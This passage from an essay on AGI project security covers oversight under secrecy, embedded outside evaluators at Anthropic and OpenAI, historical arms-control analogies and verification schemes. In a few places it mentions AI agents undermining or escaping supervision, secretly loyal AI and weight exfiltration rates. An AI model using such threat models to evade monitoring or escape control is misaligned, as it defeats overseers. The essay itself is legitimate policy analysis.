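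These checks don't always favour caution. The Atomic Energy Act created a joint committee of Congress with unusually good access to nuclear secrets. Its chairman from 1949, Senator McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee made the programme more accountable to elected politicians, but those politicians wanted more weapons.

The command premise is therefore too general. How far a state can be trusted depends on who governs it and how free its courts and legislature are, just as trust in a company depends on who runs it and how free its board is. But a single state project does remove a check that private development still has, because competing companies can expose one another's failures and none of them controls all the best AI.

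### Would the safeguards work in secret?

Gladstone AI doesn't want officials to run a national project from day to day, because most of the specialists it consulted thought officials would run it badly. It suggests that the Department of Energy supervise the project, while AI companies do the research and investors share the profits from models that are safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI. Several people would have to approve major decisions, and nobody would be allowed to use a very persuasive AI alone. The overseers would talk directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did.

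Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how to make AGI development safer if the government centralised it, but takes no position on whether it should. Under the proposals, researchers would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever training reached a new scale, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Researchers who disagreed with the leadership could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

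Some of these measures would work well in secret. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Other measures depend on outsiders finding out when someone breaks the rules.

| Safeguard | How secrecy would affect it |
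| --- | --- |
| Emergency warnings to leaders | Little effect, but leaders can ignore them |
| Several people approve major decisions | Works if they don't all owe their jobs to the same person |
| Overseers talk directly to researchers | Works if the overseers have clearances and technical knowledge |
| Board that can block training | Weaker, because the leadership may control what the board learns |
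| Protection for whistleblowers | Much weaker, because they can't go to the public |

The American record on secret oversight is mixed. From 2006 a secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and some members of Congress knew about it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court, sitting in public, ruled that it exceeded what Congress had authorised. The secret court had normally heard only the government's side. Congress has since provided for independent lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government in that court's important cases, and a board overseeing AGI could use critics in the same way.

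Inspectors need independence as well as access. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Those dismissals were public, but if a president dismissed the auditors of a secret AI project, few people might know the auditors had existed.

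Gladstone AI admits that security conflicts with oversight, because information about major decisions has to stay within a small group and checks take time. It wants checks in place before anyone needs them and a public commitment to democratic control. Congress could at least publish the rules on who has to approve what, who can order a pause, and whom a worried researcher may tell, since none of that would help a spy copy a model.

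## Can a project be protected without these harms?

People have proposed several ways to protect a project strongly without alarming rivals, hiding errors or leaving a few untrustworthy people in command. The most ambitious would end the rivalry between states. The most modest would have companies publish more, though test results and safety arguments are harder to publish without revealing a project's secrets than the rules for ordering a pause are.

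### Guard the weights and publish the rest

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project against training AGI in secret proposes that companies keep the weights away from terrorists but let the public know what their best systems can do. Once its models reached certain test scores, a company would post its internal models' best results on a public leaderboard. It would also publish a safety case, a documented argument that its systems don't endanger people, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.

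Kokotajlo once opposed this kind of openness because he expected it to intensify the race. He now thinks the Chinese government will find out what is happening anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He also argues that a safety case wouldn't help a rival go faster.

He is probably right about safety cases, but access to models is different. If one researcher in a thousand worked for a foreign intelligence agency, a group of ten thousand would include about ten spies. They couldn't copy the weights through a monitored connection, but they could collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation. The connection itself would also break the isolation that SL5 requires. A project at SL5 could publish its test results and safety case, but it would have to bring researchers on site to use the model.

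Kokotajlo's plan would do a lot to expose hidden errors, because so many people could look for them. It would do less to change who is in command, since he accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though with better-informed critics watching.

### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these "embedded" evaluators would observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and talk directly to staff. This arrangement is compatible with SL5, unlike access for ten thousand remote users, because a few people on site can pass background checks and work under escort.

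Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet settled what such evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. It chose the consultancy Accenture as its first partner and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

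In October Anthropic went further with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this arrangement as a substitute for full publication, since some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors.

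OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access", including to source code, training data and conversations with researchers. The terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
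| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their controls, over four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run at first |
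| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its team of six is allowed to explain publicly the conditions it worked under. That right matters because readers can then tell whether an evaluation that found no problems was thorough or missed most of the project.

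In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. For example, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed raised similar objections. They have a grievance, because OpenAI had reportedly accused them of improperly sharing information while working with outsiders, but they also saw such negotiations from inside the company.

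METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study begun before the pledges, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the study's main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thinks that publishing the evidence would have shown others how to go faster.

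McCandlish has a point, but someone could also reasonably refuse to take METR's word. A company can publish its test scores without giving away its methods, but it can't fully explain why its research is accelerating without describing the methods responsible. A foreign government reading the report would learn that a leading American company was speeding up but not how, which would hardly reassure it.

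Secrecy also restricts evaluators. A METR researcher, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes having to explain in advance how each question for an earlier risk report bore on the danger of misaligned AI. This left no room for open-ended questions that might have revealed an unexpected problem. In one exercise, only one METR employee was allowed to know the details, and he had to keep them from his own manager for three weeks.

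Better access wouldn't solve everything either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn from tests how a model will behave outside them. Evaluators also can't overrule bad leadership, though they can warn the public about it.

### What is worth keeping secret?

Disclosure would be easier if governments and companies agreed on which secrets matter. The American government had to decide this in the 1970s for cryptography, the science of codes, a field the NSA had previously had almost to itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. The next year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' society running the relevant conferences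 that publishing such work might break arms export laws. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

In 1981, a study group proposed a compromise in which researchers would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA asked for few changes, and public research on codes flourished.

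Some secrets in cryptography lasted much longer than others. Mathematicians working for British intelligence found the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics, including Diffie and Hellman, rediscovered them within a few years. In 1974, designers at IBM discovered a powerful way to break ciphers and agreed with the NSA not to reveal it, and outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. IBM had built resistance to the attack into the American standard cipher, which protected the public while the attack stayed secret. An AI project could likewise fix a dangerous problem it finds and keep the details secret, but it should not count on 16 years of secrecy, because far more people work on AI now than worked on ciphers then.

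By 1982 the Reagan administration was worried about Soviet use of American science in general. The National Academies asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that the Soviet Union had gained a lot of Western technology, mostly through purchases, spying and other channels, and very little from open university research. The panel contrasted security by secrecy with security by accomplishment, staying ahead by doing better research. It feared that broad secrecy would slow American science more than it slowed the Soviet Union.

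The panel wanted no limits on university research unless a technology met four conditions. The table extrapolates these conditions to AI systems, which the panel did not have in mind.

| Condition | Weights of a leading model | A new training method | General test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The field moves fast and ideas soon reach practical use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has direct military uses, or is dual-use and shows how to make something | Yes | Yes | No |
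| It would soon give the rival a significant military benefit | Probably | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The rival can't get it from a less careful source | Yes | Often no | Varies |

On this view, a project should guard its weights and a few of its methods, and publish general results. Officials have often described this approach as building high walls around narrow areas. It lets rivals see more of the project's work and outsiders check more of it, and it gives the state fewer secrets to control. But whoever decides what to protect can change that decision later, and a frightened government will be tempted to make more of the work secret.

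Security by accomplishment also works better for a leader whose rivals are slow to copy its work. Soviet industry was slow to turn published science into products, whereas an AI company can try out a competitor's method within weeks. A project that protects itself by moving faster also has less time for caution, and having that time was the main reason for protecting the project.

### Giving rivals the locks

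A government may also want its rivals to have good security. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a few American soldiers guarded bombs on allied bases. These locks stop a weapon from working until someone enters a code. His officials realised that a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as a rogue American one. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan, and the administration was happy for the Soviets to hear about them.

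The Americans shared the idea and purpose of the locks but kept the circuits secret. The Soviet Union later had its own locks. It is hard to know how much the Americans influenced this, because Soviet leaders already had good reasons to keep their generals under control.

Helping with the equipment itself proved much harder. In the 1990s the United States decided against giving China the technology. After 2001 it considered giving it to Pakistan, but worried about breaking the law and revealing how American warheads worked. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch. The United States gave Pakistan fences, vehicles and training instead.

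The nearest equivalents for AI are designs for guarding model weights and tools that detect when an agent tries to escape or sabotage its own supervision. The SL5 draft is already public, so a Chinese company can use it to protect its models from criminals. Software with public code would also avoid some of Pakistan's worry, because the recipient could inspect it.

Sharing AI safety methods with a rival can be riskier than sharing locks for bombs, because some of those methods also make AI more useful. Techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably, for example, will also help an army use it. Better Chinese security would also keep out American spies, and supporters of deterrence by sabotage want the most capable states to be able to break in. Sharing defences might still calm a rival by showing that the leader doesn't depend on the rival's security being weak. It wouldn't make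 the people in command of any project more trustworthy, because the defences would protect the project no matter who controlled it.

### Inspection and its price

Rivals who want more than goodwill have to inspect each other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why this so often fails, using what it calls the transparency-security trade-off. Both sides could usually keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. But they keep arming if catching a cheat would take more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

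Coe and Vaynman find this problem among the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. UN inspectors needed access to sensitive Iraqi sites, some of which also housed the people who protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed many such sites. A few weeks later, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier, so its obstruction of the inspectors was poor evidence that it still had them.

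Better inspection methods could help two states reach an agreement. Suppose they want at least an 80% chance of catching a violation each year, and each visit has a 30% chance of finding one. They need five visits a year, which give an 83% chance. If each visit reveals enough of the leader's methods to shorten its lead by a month, and the leader will give up at most three months, they can't agree. They could agree if each visit revealed half as much, because five visits would then shorten the lead by two and a half months. They could also agree if each visit had a 45% chance of finding a violation, because three visits would then be enough.

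One approach for AI is to count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations and would verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, but not how anyone's models worked. A full list of data centres would also show attackers what to target, though satellites already reveal the biggest ones. Counting chips is much less useful for checking the limits on research, because some research needs little computing power.

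Another approach checks what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A monitoring device might record digital fingerprints of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors would later pick moments at random, and a computer on site that both sides trust would rerun the work declared for those moments to see if the fingerprints matched.

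If 1% of the work was undeclared, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. Each check need only produce a yes or a no, so all 300 would reveal 300 bits, compared with the eight trillion in the one-terabyte model from the earlier example. This could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off a great deal, because inspectors would get reliable answers without obtaining the secrets.

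Baker and colleagues concede that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these devices. Both governments would have to trust hardware that either might have tampered with, and every device inside an isolated network gives a spy another way in. The biological inspectors of the 1990s couldn't tell what a fermenter was for. An AI inspector could use matching fingerprints to confirm only that the developer had declared its work accurately, and someone would still have to judge whether that work was safe. These methods could therefore reassure a rival about a project's size, but they wouldn't reveal a flaw in its AI or restrain its leaders.

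### Owning the danger together

In 1946 the American government considered a more radical answer to the inspection problem, having no national projects to inspect. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on controlling atomic energy, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its expert advisers. Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas for the plan, which went well beyond Bohr's wartime proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb.

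The advisers decided that inspection alone would fail, because a country with its own uranium mines and reactors could always claim peaceful purposes, and inspectors would have to prove what it intended. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving safer work to individual countries. A government caught mining uranium would then be breaking the rules, whatever its reason. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have some on theirs, and probably a year or more to respond. The Authority's scientists would also do leading research, because people who only policed other people's work might not recognise a new danger.

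President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch weakened the proposal for international ownership of mines and added swift punishment for violators, which neither the Soviet Union nor any other country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. A few days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific, and in August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which had strict secrecy rules. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

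Baruch's changes made refusal easier, but Stalin would probably have refused the original plan too. He wanted his own bomb, and foreigners running mines and plants on Soviet soil would have opened up a country he kept closed. To him, the plan also preserved an American advantage, because if the system collapsed, American scientists would still know how to make a bomb and Soviet scientists might not. The United States did not want to disarm before it could check on other countries.

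The idea has modern supporters. Guerreschi leads a coalition that wants a "Baruch Plan for AI" and is trying to reach the dozen people it thinks could persuade President Trump to propose one with China.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed current proposal. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said its first two principles are buying time and "total research transparency". Companies would keep their data centres, but nearly everything their researchers could see, such as code and experimental results, would be open to everyone, including rival states. Outsiders could pay to run their own experiments on the newest models. Only the weights and a small amount of other material would stay locked away,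 even from the researchers.

The United States and China would each send auditors to check the other's sites and chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that each country could be confident of having at least 98.5% of the other's chips under inspection. But if a country had ten million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a large secret data centre.

If it worked, Plan A would address all three harms. Rivals would have little to guess about, thousands of outsiders could look for errors, and an executive who trained a secretly loyal AI would leave a record. The two governments could conceivably collude to hide something, but they would have to hide it from each other's experts and the public.

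The obvious objection is that it gives away what thieves want. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who stress that they are not security experts, give very rough estimates of how much of the progress in methods would leak under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of progress in methods that would leak |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly all research is public | About 67% |
| Researchers work at guarded sites and come and go; auditors' edited reports come out | About 47% |
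| Researchers and auditors can't leave or communicate with outsiders | About 14% |

If these guesses are roughly right, nearly half of the methods would leak under moderate secrecy, and the most effective arrangement would mean confining its own inspectors. Full openness would then be 20 percentage points worse than guarded sites, but it would allow far more scrutiny.

The weights would also be less secure than under the SL5 draft. Plan A would let about a megabyte a second leave a research data centre, so a one-terabyte model could in principle be stolen in less than 12 days, compared with two and a half years under the much tighter cap in the earlier example. A thief would have to buy the capacity at auction and disguise the weights in files that anyone could read. That would be difficult, though perhaps not for a skilled state or a very capable AI.

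Published methods could eventually make the data centres less important. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan, one critic argues that open research will probably produce a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, as it did with language models until 2023, it would halve 15 times in ten years. A system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would then need about three. The critic would let only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods, and would have Chinese officials present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

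Kokotajlo replies that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter rules if their drawbacks can be reduced. Plan A is also meant to slow the discovery of new methods, so that fewer can leak, and to get most improvement from larger training runs instead. Another participant notes that the critic's alternative has a similar weakness. If both governments knew a method that ran on very little hardware, each could use it and the other might never find out.

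Tom Davidson, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, warns that relying on larger training runs would build up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that both countries could quickly turn to unrestricted research if the agreement collapsed. By then they would also have most of the same methods, so neither would be far enough ahead to have much time for caution.

The METR researcher writing at Planned Obsolescence likes the plan but expects something weaker, based on outside auditors. Total transparency would expose some of the most valuable secrets of the world's most powerful companies, and the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead over China. The leading country would lose most at the start, in exchange for restraint from others that it could verify only later. Baruch tried to avoid that bargain by proposing that the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working,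 but Gromyko rejected the proposal.
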